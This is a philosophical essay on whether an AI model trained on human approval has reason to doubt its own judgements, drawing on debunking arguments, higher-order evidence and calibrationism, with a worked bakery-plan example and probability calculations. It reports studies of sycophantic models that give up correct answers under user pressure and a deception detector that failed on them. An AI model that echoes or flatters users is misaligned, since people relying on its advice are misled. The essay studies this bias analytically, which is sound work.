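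Training changes the model, and there the evidence is less direct. The warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study mostly kept their scores on standard general knowledge and mathematics tests, although the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. This suggests that they still had most of the knowledge but used it less well in open conversation. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, several models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones once the user named an alternative. Someone weighing the user's opinion as evidence would give way less when they had more evidence of their own. Yao and colleagues call the behaviour compliance, which sounds right to me, though a pattern in answers can't prove what causes it.

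Other evidence suggests that a wrong suggestion can distort a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Yao and colleagues cite research by Joswin and colleagues, who looked there for the correct answer while such a suggestion was in the prompt. The more authoritative the source of the suggestion, the less of the correct answer they could recover. This effect could disappear when the suggestion is removed, in which case the model still has the knowledge but can't fully use it while the suggestion is present.

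Researchers might hope to find a signal that marks an answer as deceptive. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On their own models it did no better than chance. Perhaps these models had no internal record of misleading anyone, or perhaps they had one that the detector wasn't built to find. (Whether a model can notice its own errors is a separate question.)

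One of the two kinds of distortion can also turn into the other. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the assistant opens with "This is a strong plan" merely to be polite, that sentence can influence its analysis of the rent and the margins. The models in these experiments moved easily towards a claim in the prompt, so an answer that began as flattery could end up as the assistant's actual estimate.

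### Did evolution reward persuasion in humans?

Natural selection may have done something similar to people. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), argue that reasoning evolved mainly to convince others and to judge what they say. By reasoning they mean the deliberate search for reasons, so the theory leaves out perception, memory and most everyday judgement. It predicts that people will be lenient with their own arguments and strict with other people's, because a speaker wants support for their own side and a listener is worse off if they accept a bad reason.

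Some evidence for this comes from *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve reasoning problems and justify their answers, and later showed them one of their own justifications as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument. Groups also do much better than individuals on some logic puzzles, as we would expect if reasoning works best when people with different views check each other.

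If the theory is right, whether a reward for persuasion leads people away from the truth depends on the audience. When listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones, being right is often the easiest way to persuade them. The same is true of the raters in approval training. The three-minute evaluators were poor judges, and so is a person reasoning alone about something they want to be true.

Critics object that reasoning is useful even without an audience. A hunter alone can find food by working out from tracks where an animal has gone. Mercier and Sperber can reply that argument was the main function of reasoning, not the only one, but the more weight they give to solitary uses, the less their theory explains. Another objection is that one-sided thinking has other possible causes. Looking for cases that fit a hypothesis is often a sensible way to test it, and people may find it easier to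 think of reasons for a view they already hold. Finally, experiments on living people can show patterns in how they reason, but are weak evidence about what selection favoured in our ancestors.

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011) that selection favoured people who deceived themselves because it made them better at deceiving others. A liar has to keep track of both the truth and the lie, and may give himself away through nervousness or effort. Someone who believes the falsehood has neither problem, and if found out can honestly plead a mistake. On this view, rewarding persuasion distorts what people believe as well as what they say.

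The main objection is that lies are hard to spot. In a 2006 review of the experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If liars usually go undetected, there is little to gain from believing one's own lies, and false beliefs have drawbacks of their own. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that most of these experiments involve strangers, low stakes and no chance to ask questions, unlike life in a small group where people know each other well. That is a fair reply, but it means that the best evidence we have doesn't test the conditions their theory needs. Other critics say that much of what von Hippel and Trivers call self-deception is just biased attention to evidence, which doesn't require the person to have known the truth at any level.

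A later experiment supports part of the theory. In *Deception and self-deception* (2019), Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele had people take an intelligence test and told some of them they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those people became more confident in their performance before they had tried to convince anyone, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. This shows that the prospect of persuading others can shift a belief within minutes, but not that evolution shaped the mind to work this way.

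The theory only partly applies to language models. A rater who reads text can't hear a shaky voice, so a model has less to gain from believing what it writes. But training can distort a model's estimates even when believing its own text gains it nothing. Training adjusts the model's internal settings in whatever way raises the score, and the model may also use some of those settings to form its estimates.

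## When is the origin of a belief a reason to doubt it?

Evolution and approval training can both move an agent's conclusions for reasons unrelated to the truth. One might reply that this doesn't matter, because a belief is true or false whatever caused it. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its own tail, and he was right about the structure.

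Kekulé's dream is harmless because chemists have plenty of other evidence about benzene. The philosopher Richard Joyce describes a case where the believer has none. Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* quotes it from Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). In this case, one pill makes people believe Napoleon won at Waterloo and another makes them believe he lost. You have always believed that he lost, and then discover that someone once slipped you the pill for that belief. Joyce thinks this discovery should obviously undermine your faith in the belief, although it doesn't show that the belief is false.

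News of the pill is an undercutting defeater, like the red lamps in the factory. The fallacy would be to treat it as a rebutting defeater and conclude that Napoleon won. You should instead stop relying on the belief until you have checked a history book.

The bakery assistant can defend its verdict by going through the rent and the margins again and pointing to the figures that support it. Ronald Dworkin thought that good reasons are enough. On his view, someone who has them can count it as luck that their upbringing inclined them towards the belief those reasons support. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, objects that this would let a person ignore even the news that a hypnotist had made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine. Dworkin accepts such consequences, but they are hard to accept. A skilled hypnotist could supply arguments along with the belief, and those arguments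 would also seem good.

Joyce also imagines a pill that disposes people to form beliefs about Napoleon, and random triggers in their surroundings determine which ones. He thinks these beliefs would be just as doubtful. Approval training is more like this pill than the original one, since it changes dispositions rather than planting beliefs one at a time. But its effects aren't random, so how much doubt it justifies depends on how the answers it favours relate to the true ones.

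### The evolutionary argument about morality

Joyce uses the pill to support an argument about moral belief. In its simplest form, Sinclair sets out such arguments like this:

1. We can plausibly explain all human moral judgements by evolution.
2. The process in these explanations doesn't track moral truth.
3. So all human moral judgements are unjustified.

The second premise usually means that the explanations never assume the judgements are true. According to Joyce, the capacity for moral judgement evolved because it made our ancestors more cooperative. On his account, we can explain why people think stealing is wrong without assuming that it is. By contrast, the ability to spot boulders was useful because there were boulders to avoid, so an explanation of that ability has to mention them.

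Sinclair points out that the conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, and a true one is hard to find. The premise can't be that a judgement is unjustified whenever we can explain it without assuming its truth, because people are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, even though tomorrow's sunrise doesn't help explain why they believe it today. It also can't be that a judgement is unjustified if the person would have made it even if it were false, because then no false belief could be justified, and some are, such as a belief based on a trustworthy friend's honest mistake.

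Sharon Street uses evolution against a theory about morality. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, opposes realists, who hold that some truths about what is good or right don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value, or that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths.
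3. If there is no relation, most of our judgements about value are probably off track.
4. The claim that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths is bad science.
5. So realists cannot give a satisfactory account of how selection shaped our values.

Street supports the first premise with judgements that people make in nearly every culture, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. A creature that saw kinship as a reason to attack would soon have no descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel that a favour calls for a favour in return. She grants that culture and reflection matter too, and that selection worked on basic tendencies to value things, long before anyone could put a moral judgement into words. The fourth premise rests on a simpler explanation. Parents who value their children leave more descendants whether or not it is independently true that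 they should value them, so that truth adds nothing to the explanation.

Joyce concludes that we have no grounds for our moral beliefs. Street would rather give up realism and say that truths about value depend on our attitudes, which would explain how we can know them. The bakery assistant can't respond this way, because approving of a plan doesn't make it bring in customers.

Vavova explains in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* that evolutionary arguments against moral beliefs need the premise that the true ones differ from the ones useful for survival and reproduction. The premise is needed because a process that doesn't select for truth can still be reliable. Selection favours beliefs that help us survive, and for dangers such as tigers, those are mostly true beliefs. Vavova finds the premise plausible for morality, since few people think that morality requires us to have as many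 babies as possible.

Likewise, the developer's page gives the assistant a reason for doubt only to the extent that agreeing with owners about their plans differs from being right about them.

### How much reassurance does an agent need?

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, since having studied there is no reason to think the distinction sound.

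Nearly every belief has some cause of this sort, so we need a way to tell the harmless ones from the rest. In a simpler case from Vavova, you take part in an experiment where you watch a short video and read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the researchers tell you that hidden cues in the video primed half the participants to read the data as you did. You can't use your conclusion that pet therapy works as evidence that you were in the other half. A researcher may dismiss the idea that someone has primed her, because it is merely possible, but there is a one in two chance that you were primed.

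Vavova uses such cases to choose between two principles:

- **The demanding principle:** you must revise your confidence in a conclusion to the extent that you lack good independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken about such matters.
- **The modest principle:** you must revise your confidence in a conclusion to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you *are* mistaken about it.

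An independent reason is one that doesn't rest on the belief under challenge or on the arguments and evidence for it. Being mistaken includes being irrational, unreliable or overconfident, as well as holding a false belief.

The demanding principle leads quickly to general scepticism. If you want independent reason to trust your eyesight, you can't appeal to anything you have seen, but you could perhaps use touch or ask a friend. If the question is whether you are dreaming, however, sight, touch and the friend's answer are all in doubt, and you have nothing independent left to appeal to. The demanding principle would then require you to give up almost everything you believe. Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because...* (2010), concludes that it must sometimes be legitimate to endorse our own reasoning from within. Vavova thinks this concedes too much, since it would also let the participant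 in the experiment trust her reading of the data. She rejects the demanding principle instead.

Under the modest principle, whether Cohen could keep his belief depends largely on what else he knew. If he had good reason to think that Harvard's W. V. Quine was mesmerising and Oxford's A. J. Ayer a bore, he could conclude that Harvard students were more likely to be swayed by a teacher's charisma, and keep his belief. In fact he thought the two universities equally good. At least one of them was misleading its students, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard, so Vavova thinks he should have lost confidence.

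The modest principle has an awkward result. Suppose that everything Cohen believed rested on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have nothing left with which to assess his reliability, so the principle wouldn't require him to revise anything. Vavova accepts this because she intends the principle for local errors and leaves global doubt as a separate problem. But it means that an agent whose fault affects all its thinking has to revise less than one with a small fault, which seems backwards.

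The bakery assistant's fault is local enough for the principle to apply. Before it read the developer's page, the assistant could trust its verdict without first proving itself a good judge of business plans. That page gave it a good independent reason for doubt, because nothing on the page depends on the assistant's opinion of the bakery. This doesn't settle how far its confidence should fall.

### Does the causal history add anything?

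White suspects that Cohen's worry is about disagreement. Cohen has learned that able people with the same evidence reject his view, and this would matter even if he knew nothing about what caused anyone's opinion. White considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen knows that if it had any, they would reject the distinction. White grants that this would undermine Cohen's belief, but he thinks any plausible explanation of why would involve disagreement, for instance, that Harvard's professors could make a strong case to such students.

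Vavova answers with cases in which nobody disagrees. If a dictator has brainwashed an entire country, the citizens' agreement with one another should not reassure them. On her view, disagreement and a suspicious origin are two kinds of evidence of error, and noticing either can lead a person to notice the other.

White also points out that many irrelevant causes of belief are harmless. He believes that Hume was born in 1711, and wouldn't believe it if he had never studied philosophy. His studies have no bearing on when Hume was born, but that gives him no reason to doubt the belief. Worsnip explains in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* that this is because studying philosophy doesn't suggest that White formed the belief irrationally.

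White's examples show that a belief's cause matters only when it is evidence of error. But the cause may be the only such evidence an agent has. In the bakery example, nobody has disagreed with the assistant and the owner is delighted, so without the page about its training, the assistant might have no reason to doubt its verdict.

In his unpublished paper *Lucky to be Rational*, Adam Elga discusses the role of luck. Someone who learns that people much like them went wrong, but still thinks they reason well, must think they were lucky. Cohen admitted this about himself. According to Vavova, Elga, like White, considers only principles of the demanding kind.

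Luck alone doesn't seem to be a reason to doubt a belief. A woman who happened to get a good mathematics teacher was lucky, but she can trust her algebra because she did well in her exams and the bridges she designed have stayed up, which is evidence that the teaching was good. The participant in the pet therapy experiment can conclude that she was lucky only by assuming that she read the data correctly, which is the point in doubt. The assistant might be lucky too, if experienced accountants happened to rate its answers about business plans and marked down flattery. It would have a reason to trust its verdict if the developer published that fact, but it can't infer the fact from the verdict seeming right.

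### Beliefs chosen by roulette

Vavova argues that evolution cannot discredit all our moral beliefs at once. If we may rely on some moral assumptions when we assess the evolutionary challenge, we can start with one as modest as the badness of pain. Selection inclined us to think pain is bad, so it led us to at least one true moral belief, and we can use such beliefs to correct others. (Whether this reply begs the question is disputed.) If we may not rely on any moral assumptions, then for all we know morality could be about anything. We then can't say that the true moral beliefs differ from the useful ones, so we have no evidence that our moral beliefs are mistaken.

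She compares this to being asked how likely it is that two sealed boxes contain the same sort of thing when one knows nothing about either. One can't say that the contents probably differ or probably match.

An opponent could object that I can sometimes tell that a belief is probably wrong without knowing anything about its subject. If I know nothing about American presidents and decide who the 19th was by drawing one of 45 names from a hat, I can see that I will probably be wrong. Vavova replies that I do know something relevant, namely that no force draws my hand to the correct slip and that the draw doesn't determine who was president. She thinks we could know the equivalent about evolution and morality only by making moral assumptions.

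Koon (2024) argues in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* that we can learn we are bad judges of a subject without knowing anything about it. A child hears the phrase "morphic resonance field" on television and asks her father whether she can reliably tell when one is present. He says no, which gives her good reason to distrust any judgement she makes about such fields, although she has no idea what they are.

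Koon then imagines a roulette wheel on which every pocket stands for a different set of beliefs about some subject, and the sets largely contradict each other. Most of the sets must therefore contain many false beliefs, whatever the subject. So a person who learns that a spin of this wheel gave them their beliefs should expect many of those beliefs to be false. Suppose there are 37 pockets and at most one set is right. If the wheel is fair, and the truth doesn't depend on where the ball lands, the chance of getting the right set is at most 1 in 37, or about 3%, even if we don't know which set that is.

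Koon thinks evolution resembles the wheel, because small changes in conditions could have given us very different moral instincts. Chimpanzees, for example, are violent and male-dominated, but their close relatives, bonobos, are more peaceful, and coalitions of females dominate their groups. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River but were absent from the south bank, where bonobos evolved.

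The example of the child seems to me to succeed clearly against Vavova's general claim, but the comparison with roulette is weaker. Koon concedes that selection would favour some instincts, such as avoiding pain and caring for one's children, in almost any conditions. So the wheel is loaded, and the chance of a correct result depends on whether it is loaded towards the truth. The chance would again average 1 in 37 for someone who knows nothing about the subject and gives each set an equal probability of being the right one, but whether ignorance justifies equal probabilities is controversial, as Vavova notes about a similar argument.

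Approval training is also biased, but here we know something about the bias. It favours agreement, at least where agreement scored higher than correction. The assistant also knows that businesses can fail even when their owners are full of hope, so it can see that agreeing with an owner may mean agreeing with something false. It doesn't have to set aside everything it knows about business to see this, and it can use that knowledge to correct itself.

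### Conclusions that suit someone

Worsnip discusses beliefs that fit a person's interests suspiciously well. One of his examples is a billionaire who believes that income tax is theft. The man is sincere, and his arguments are fairly sophisticated. Worsnip reasons as follows:

1. The convenience of a belief is some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it.
2. Evidence of motivated reasoning is some evidence that the belief is irrational.
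3. A person with evidence that a belief of theirs is irrational should lower their confidence in it.
4. So a person should lower their confidence in a suspiciously convenient belief.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased by a wish to reach a certain conclusion. People can seldom believe something just because they want to, but the wish leads them to look for evidence on one side, give it too much weight, or misread evidence on the other side. They usually don't notice, so they feel they have simply followed the arguments. If the billionaire reasoned without bias, it is a coincidence that he reached the same conclusion bias would have led him to. Such a coincidence can happen, but it is harder to believe when someone reaches many convenient conclusions, as with a judge whose readings of the law always match her politics.

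The main objection is to the third premise. Some philosophers hold that an argument deserves the weight its actual strength warrants, however convenient its conclusion. On this view, if the billionaire's arguments are in fact excellent, he has no reason to become less confident. Worsnip grants that a motivated reasoner may be lucky enough to favour the better argument. But the billionaire can't tell from the inside whether he is that lucky reasoner or one of the many who favour a worse one. Worsnip also asks only for some loss of confidence, which is a modest response to a real risk of bias.

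Training rewarded answers that suited the user, so the user's wishes can bias the assistant's conclusions much as the billionaire's wish to protect his fortune biases his, even if the assistant wants nothing itself. One favourable verdict for one hopeful owner is weak evidence of this bias. Forty in a row would be much stronger evidence, but an assistant that sees a single conversation can't look for that pattern, while the developer can.

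### When do people treat an explanation as discrediting?

Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo's *When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations* reports five experiments on how people respond when they learn where a belief came from, whereas the arguments above concern how they ought to respond. In the first experiment, 173 adults read about a man, Michael, whose brain scan shows activity in a certain region when he expresses a belief, for example that there is a God or that germs cause some diseases. Michael then learns more about the region from a reliable textbook. Participants rated how this should change his confidence, from −3 (much more confident that the belief is false) to 3 (much more confident that it is true).

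The average rating was 1.36 when the textbook linked the region to true beliefs and −0.40 when it linked the region to false ones. Both averages are in the sensible direction, although in the second case participants didn't think that Michael should lose confidence in his moral beliefs. But the average was also positive, at 0.83, in a group that learned only that the region is active when people express beliefs on that subject, which is no evidence either way.

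Plunkett and colleagues suspected that this group had assumed Michael's brain was working normally and had taken that as a sign of reliability. In the second experiment, they told 107 people that activity in the region had no connection with whether a belief was true. They also told half the participants that Michael's region was working normally and the other half that it was working abnormally. The averages were 0.75 for the first half and −0.06 for the second. A third experiment, with 258 people, found the same pattern for explanations from genetics and psychology, though the effects were smaller (0.34 and −0.17). The researchers had excluded almost as many people as they kept, mostly for failing reading checks, but the significant effects remained when they included everyone who finished.

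In the third experiment, the researchers also asked people about their own beliefs. Participants expected to become more confident if science traced their belief to a normal process or the opposite belief to an abnormal one. The fourth experiment showed that "normal" mattered in the sense of working properly. The fifth looked further at how people's existing beliefs influence these judgements. The researchers found some evidence that people judge such explanations in ways that favour what they already think.

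It is often reasonable to trust something that works properly, as we trust working eyes to show us what is there. But a model trained on approval works as designed when it wins approval, so a report that it is working normally is little evidence that its answers are true. If these findings carry over from brains to language models, such a report would reassure people more than it should.

### Approval training, subject by subject

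Under the modest principle, the assistant should ask, for each kind of question, whether raters were likely to approve false answers or reject true ones. This depends mostly on whether they could check the answers and whether they wanted a particular answer. The table gives four cases, with the reason for doubt that these two conditions suggest in each.

| Question | Could raters check the answer? | Did they want a particular answer? | Reason for doubt |
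|---|---|---|---|
| What does the rent come to in a year? | Yes, in a minute | Rarely | Very weak |
| Does muscle turn into fat if you stop exercising? | Yes, if they looked it up | Only if they already believed it | Moderate when the assistant agrees with a user's mistake |
| What does this passage in a rare language mean? | No | Rarely | Weak, though the ratings offer no reassurance |
| Will this bakery still be open in five years? | No | Yes, if it was their own | Strong when the answer is yes |

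The two principles disagree about the rare language. Raters who can't read a language will tend to prefer the translation that reads best, whether or not it is accurate. Under the demanding principle, the assistant should distrust its translation unless it has other evidence that it translates well. Under the modest principle, it may rely on what it learned from text before anyone rated its answers, unless it has reason to think the ratings made its translations worse. The modest principle seems more sensible here. But raters may also have preferred translations that came without any admission of doubt, in which case the assistant should be wary of how certain it sounds, even if the translation is accurate.

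Being able to check answers helps raters approve the true ones only if they do check. A rater with two hundred answers to get through may not look anything up, so the assistant can't assume that approval tracked the truth whenever an answer could have been checked.

A single verdict often depends on the answers to several kinds of question. The assistant's approval of the bakery depends on arithmetic and a forecast of customers, and how much doubt about the forecast matters depends on the plan. If the forecast is 200 customers a day and the bakery breaks even at 60, the forecast could be too high by 140 and the bakery would still cover its costs. If it breaks even at 190, the verdict depends almost entirely on the forecast, which is the part of the assistant's judgement that training is most likely to have distorted.

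### The felt force of an argument

An agent trained to persuade has an additional problem, because it can't treat the felt force of its own arguments as good evidence that their conclusions are true. For most reasoners, the force of an argument is some evidence for its conclusion, because true conclusions are usually easier to argue for. How good the evidence is depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{the argument convinces} \mid \text{its conclusion is true})}{P(\text{the argument convinces} \mid \text{its conclusion is false})}$$

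Suppose that, before training, an agent finds 80% of its arguments for true conclusions convincing, and 20% of its arguments for false ones. It is four times as likely to find an argument convincing if the conclusion is true, so its conviction is useful evidence. Training then rewards it for making a convincing case whatever the conclusion, and the figures rise to 95% and 90%. The agent now finds more of its arguments convincing, but the ratio has fallen to about 1.06, so its conviction is almost no evidence that a conclusion is true.

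White imagines discovering that a coin flip in your head settled your view on some moral question, heads for and tails against. He agrees that this would be a reason for doubt, because you would not have reasoned about the question. Worsnip changes the case so that the coin starts a process of reasoning, perhaps the best available for whichever side it picked. You would then have reached your view by following good arguments. Worsnip thinks the discovery would be just as disturbing, and it is hard to disagree, since you would have been equally impressed by the case for the other side if the coin had landed the other way.

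For an agent trained to persuade, an instruction to defend a position, or a first guess that it then argues for, might play the role of the coin. If the agent can argue equally forcefully for either side, the force of its argument is no reason to prefer the side it argued for.

Training that rewards an agent for convincing other people may not lead it to convince itself. A barrister can give a moving speech for a client she believes is guilty. If the agent similarly keeps its own judgement apart from its advocacy, its sense of a good argument may still be useful. But this separation is hard to rely on, since in Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment, just expecting to persuade others made people more confident. A language model also learns what a good argument looks like largely from human writing, so an argument selected because it convinces people may well convince the model too.

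The agent can keep its arguments. If the case for the bakery relies on the rent in the lease, the owner can read the lease, and the assistant's training doesn't make that figure any weaker as evidence. But the assistant has to discount its impression that the figures together make a convincing case.

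## How far should confidence fall?

Discounting an impression could mean doubting it a little or ignoring it altogether. Calibrationists hold that how much to discount an impression depends on how often conclusions of the same kind, reached in the same conditions, are true. Pilots at Aisha's altitude get their fuel calculations right half the time, so on this view she should be 50% confident that she can reach Hawaii. If they were right 60% of the time, she should be 60% confident.

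Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, divides calibrationism into two principles. The first is that an agent's confidence should equal its expected reliability, which is the probability it should give to having judged correctly. The second, called independence, is that the agent must estimate that reliability without relying on the reasoning in doubt.

The first principle has little effect without the second. Schoenfield imagines a cocky pilot who accepts the warning about her altitude and would have put her chances of a correct answer at 50% before she began. After doing the sums, she reasons that they show she has enough fuel, and that this is the answer she gave, so she must have got it right this time. The bakery assistant could dismiss the developer's page in the same way.

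### Why set aside good reasons?

Independence is hardest to accept when the reasoning was in fact good. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) imagines a volunteer in an experiment who is given a practice puzzle, which says that all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. She correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell her that they had already drugged her coffee. The drug makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, although they feel quite normal. She has watched videos of these people insisting on absurd answers, and she does not know that she is immune.

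Christensen thinks she should still lose a good deal of confidence. He asks whether it would be reasonable for her to bet heavily on her answer. He also asks whether a doctor who heard the same news after working out a dose for a critically ill patient could prescribe it without asking a colleague to check. If the doctor must ask, it is because the news should make her less sure of the dose.

If the volunteer could use her reasoning at full strength, she could prove that she is immune to the drug, because it makes people get the puzzle wrong and she got it right. Christensen points out that this argument isn't circular in the usual sense, since its premises are the puzzle, her answer and some undisputed facts about the drug, none of which presupposes that she is immune. But the people in the videos could make the same argument for their absurd answers, and some might. Christensen concludes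 that she must "bracket" her reasons, at least in part, even though they are conclusive.

It is harder to say exactly what to bracket, and Christensen admits in *Formulating Independence* that a reasonably precise version of the principle is tricky to find. One difficulty is that the same evidence can matter in two ways. The bakery's five-year forecast supports the assistant's verdict, and it also shows that the verdict depends on something raters could hardly check. The assistant should set aside that support but still treat the dependence as a reason for caution.

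### What an agreeing verdict is worth

Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time when it judges a business plan for itself, but in 40% of cases it simply echoes the owner. Every owner thinks their plan is sound, so the owner's view carries no information. Suppose also that half of all plans are sound. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 plans, we would expect the following:

| What the assistant does | 500 sound plans | 500 unsound plans |
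|---|---|---|
| Echoes the owner and says yes | 200 | 200 |
| Judges for itself and says yes | 240 | 60 |
| Judges for itself and says no | 60 | 240 |

The assistant says yes 700 times and is right in 440 of them, or about 63%. It says no 300 times and is right in 240 of them, which is 80%. In terms of probabilities:

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.8}{(0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.8) + (0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2)} = \frac{0.88}{1.40} \approx 0.63$$

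$$P(\text{unsound} \mid \text{no}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.48}{0.60} = 0.80$$

Echoes are always yeses, so every no comes from the assistant's own judgement and is as reliable as that judgement. Of the 700 yeses, 400 are echoes, which are right only half the time, and the other 300 come from the assistant's judgement.

Overall, the assistant's verdicts are right 68% of the time. If it used that figure for every verdict, it would be too confident when it agreed with owners and not confident enough when it disagreed. So a calibrationist has to ask how reliable the assistant is when it gives this answer to this sort of person. The developer's page helps because it shows the direction of the bias.

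If *a* is the assistant's accuracy when it judges for itself and *e* is the share of cases in which it echoes, a yes deserves confidence

$$\frac{e + (1-e)\,a}{1+e}$$

With *a* at 80%, this gives 75% if the assistant echoes a tenth of the time, 53% if it echoes four times in five, and 50% if it always echoes. The result never falls below 50%, because an echo is no evidence for or against the answer. Christensen's drug is worse, since the people it affects would do better by guessing. Some philosophers he has talked to think the volunteer should be no more than 20% confident in her answer, and others are equally sure that she should stay fully confident.

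The bakery assistant doesn't know its echo rate, but its confidence in a single verdict should depend only on its average estimate of that rate. If it thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 80%, the average is 40%, so it should still be 63% confident in a yes. A successful repair would lower the rate, but how much the assistant can count on one is a separate question.

Two of the assumptions matter more. If only three plans in ten are sound, the assistant should be 42% confident in a yes and 90% confident in a no, so an assistant that ignored how often bakeries fail could estimate its bias correctly and still be badly overconfident. The example also assumes that the assistant echoes equally often in clear and doubtful cases. If it echoes only when the figures leave it undecided, it should be more than 63% confident in a yes to an obviously strong plan.

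The result changes if the user knows something. Suppose an accountant with no stake in the bakery tells the assistant that the plan is sound. She is right 70% of the time, and her mistakes have no connection with those the assistant makes when it judges for itself. With even odds again, the assistant's confidence in its own verdict should be

$$\text{if it agrees: } \frac{0.7 \times 0.88}{0.7 \times 0.88 + 0.3 \times 0.52} \approx 0.80 \qquad \text{if it disagrees: } \frac{0.3 \times 0.48}{0.3 \times 0.48 + 0.7 \times 0.12} \approx 0.63$$

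The two figures have almost exactly swapped, but the bias still weakens only the agreeing verdict. An assistant that never echoed the accountant would deserve 90% confidence when it agreed with her and the same 63% when it disagreed. Disagreement is now less trustworthy only because the other person is competent. If the accountant were right 80% of the time, the assistant should be 50% confident in its verdict when they disagreed. Christensen describes friends in that position, who divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. They have been right equally often in past disagreements, so he thinks each should now be about equally confident in the two answers. If the accountant were right 90% of the time, the assistant should accept her verdict over its own, and doing so would not be sycophancy.

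### Calibrating to the verdict or to the evidence

The calculations above don't use the rent or the margins. They give 63% for any yes, including one based on a blunder, and many critics think this makes rationality too easy. Schoenfield gives the example of someone with an excellent record at simple reasoning about coins. She sees a coin land heads a hundred times and concludes that it must land tails next. If she only has to match her confidence to her record, her confidence in tails is rational.

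Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, describe two doctors. Anton, an anaesthetist, works out correctly that his patient needs dose B. The hospital chef then tells him that he has eaten mushrooms that make doctors prescribe the right dose only 60% of the time. The chef is mistaken and the mushrooms were harmless, but neither man knows this. Anna gets the same evidence and the same news, but she has misread the evidence and chosen dose A. If each doctor matches confidence to reliability, Anton ends up 60% confident in B and Anna 60% confident in A, and the rule doesn't make Anton more rational than Anna.

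Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose that the agent should have that confidence in whichever option its evidence actually favours. On this version, both doctors should be 60% confident in B. Only Anton's state is fully rational, which is the result most people want.

Schoenfield objects that Anna can't use this advice, because she would have to know which dose the evidence favours, and the chef's confession gave her reason to doubt her judgement about that. Principles of this kind can also lead to double counting. Suppose a mother is 80% confident that her child will win a dance competition, and learns that her confidence in her children has always been 20 points too high. She infers that her evidence supports 60%. But if her confidence should be 20 points below whatever the evidence supports, she must lower it to 40%, which is absurd.

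Schoenfield suggests treating calibration as a principle of reasoning, which guides an agent from one thought to the next. Whether the resulting belief fits the evidence is a separate question, usually one for an observer. In the bakery case, the assistant has said yes and has no independent way to check its answer, so its confidence should move to 63%. An accountant who later finds that the figures never favoured the plan can still fault the assistant for saying yes.

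Calibration also discards good evidence. Suppose that whenever the assistant judges for itself, it reads the figures in a plan correctly, and that it is wrong 20% of the time only because the figures are misleading. A plan is then 80% likely to be sound if its figures favour it, and 20% likely if they count against it. The figures favour the plan in 500 of the 700 cases where the assistant says yes. In those 500 cases the assistant already has grounds for 80% confidence, but calibration lowers its confidence to 63%.

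Christensen accepts that this is a real loss. He describes a scientist who knows on Sunday that a certain result would be excellent evidence for her hypothesis. She also knows that if she gets that result on Monday but learns that someone has drugged her breakfast coffee, she will have to doubt the hypothesis. The drug does not affect the experiment, so she can see on Sunday that the hypothesis would probably still be true in that case. She can therefore predict that the opinion she would have to hold on Monday would be too cautious.

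The calibrationist can answer that the agent can't tell which cases are the ones where caution wastes good evidence. In the other 200 cases, the assistant said yes to plans that the figures count against, and those cases may look the same to it. If it kept 80% confidence in all 700 plans, it would expect 560 to be sound, but only 440 would be.

### Does sound reasoning keep its authority?

Defenders of the right-reasons view think that someone who has reasoned well may keep their conclusion, whatever they learn about altitudes or drugs. The case of Ferdinand shows the view's appeal. The premises entail that he isn't a bull, and they still do after the volunteer hears about her coffee, because new information can't undo an entailment. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, she should keep believing that he isn't a bull. The view also distinguishes Anton from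 Anna without a special principle, since he read the evidence correctly and she did not.

Michael Titelbaum supports the view with an argument about epistemic akrasia, which is believing something while judging that the belief is probably irrational or probably unsupported by one's evidence. Suppose the bakery's figures require the assistant to believe that the plan is sound, but it could rationally think they forbid this belief. If it did think so, the assistant would be akratic if it kept the belief, and would fail to believe what the figures require if it dropped it. Titelbaum assumes that akrasia is irrational, so neither option is rational, and the assistant can't have been rational in misjudging what the figures require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". He does allow an agent to be unsure which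 situation it is in, so the assistant may wonder, for example, whether the owner pasted in the right lease.

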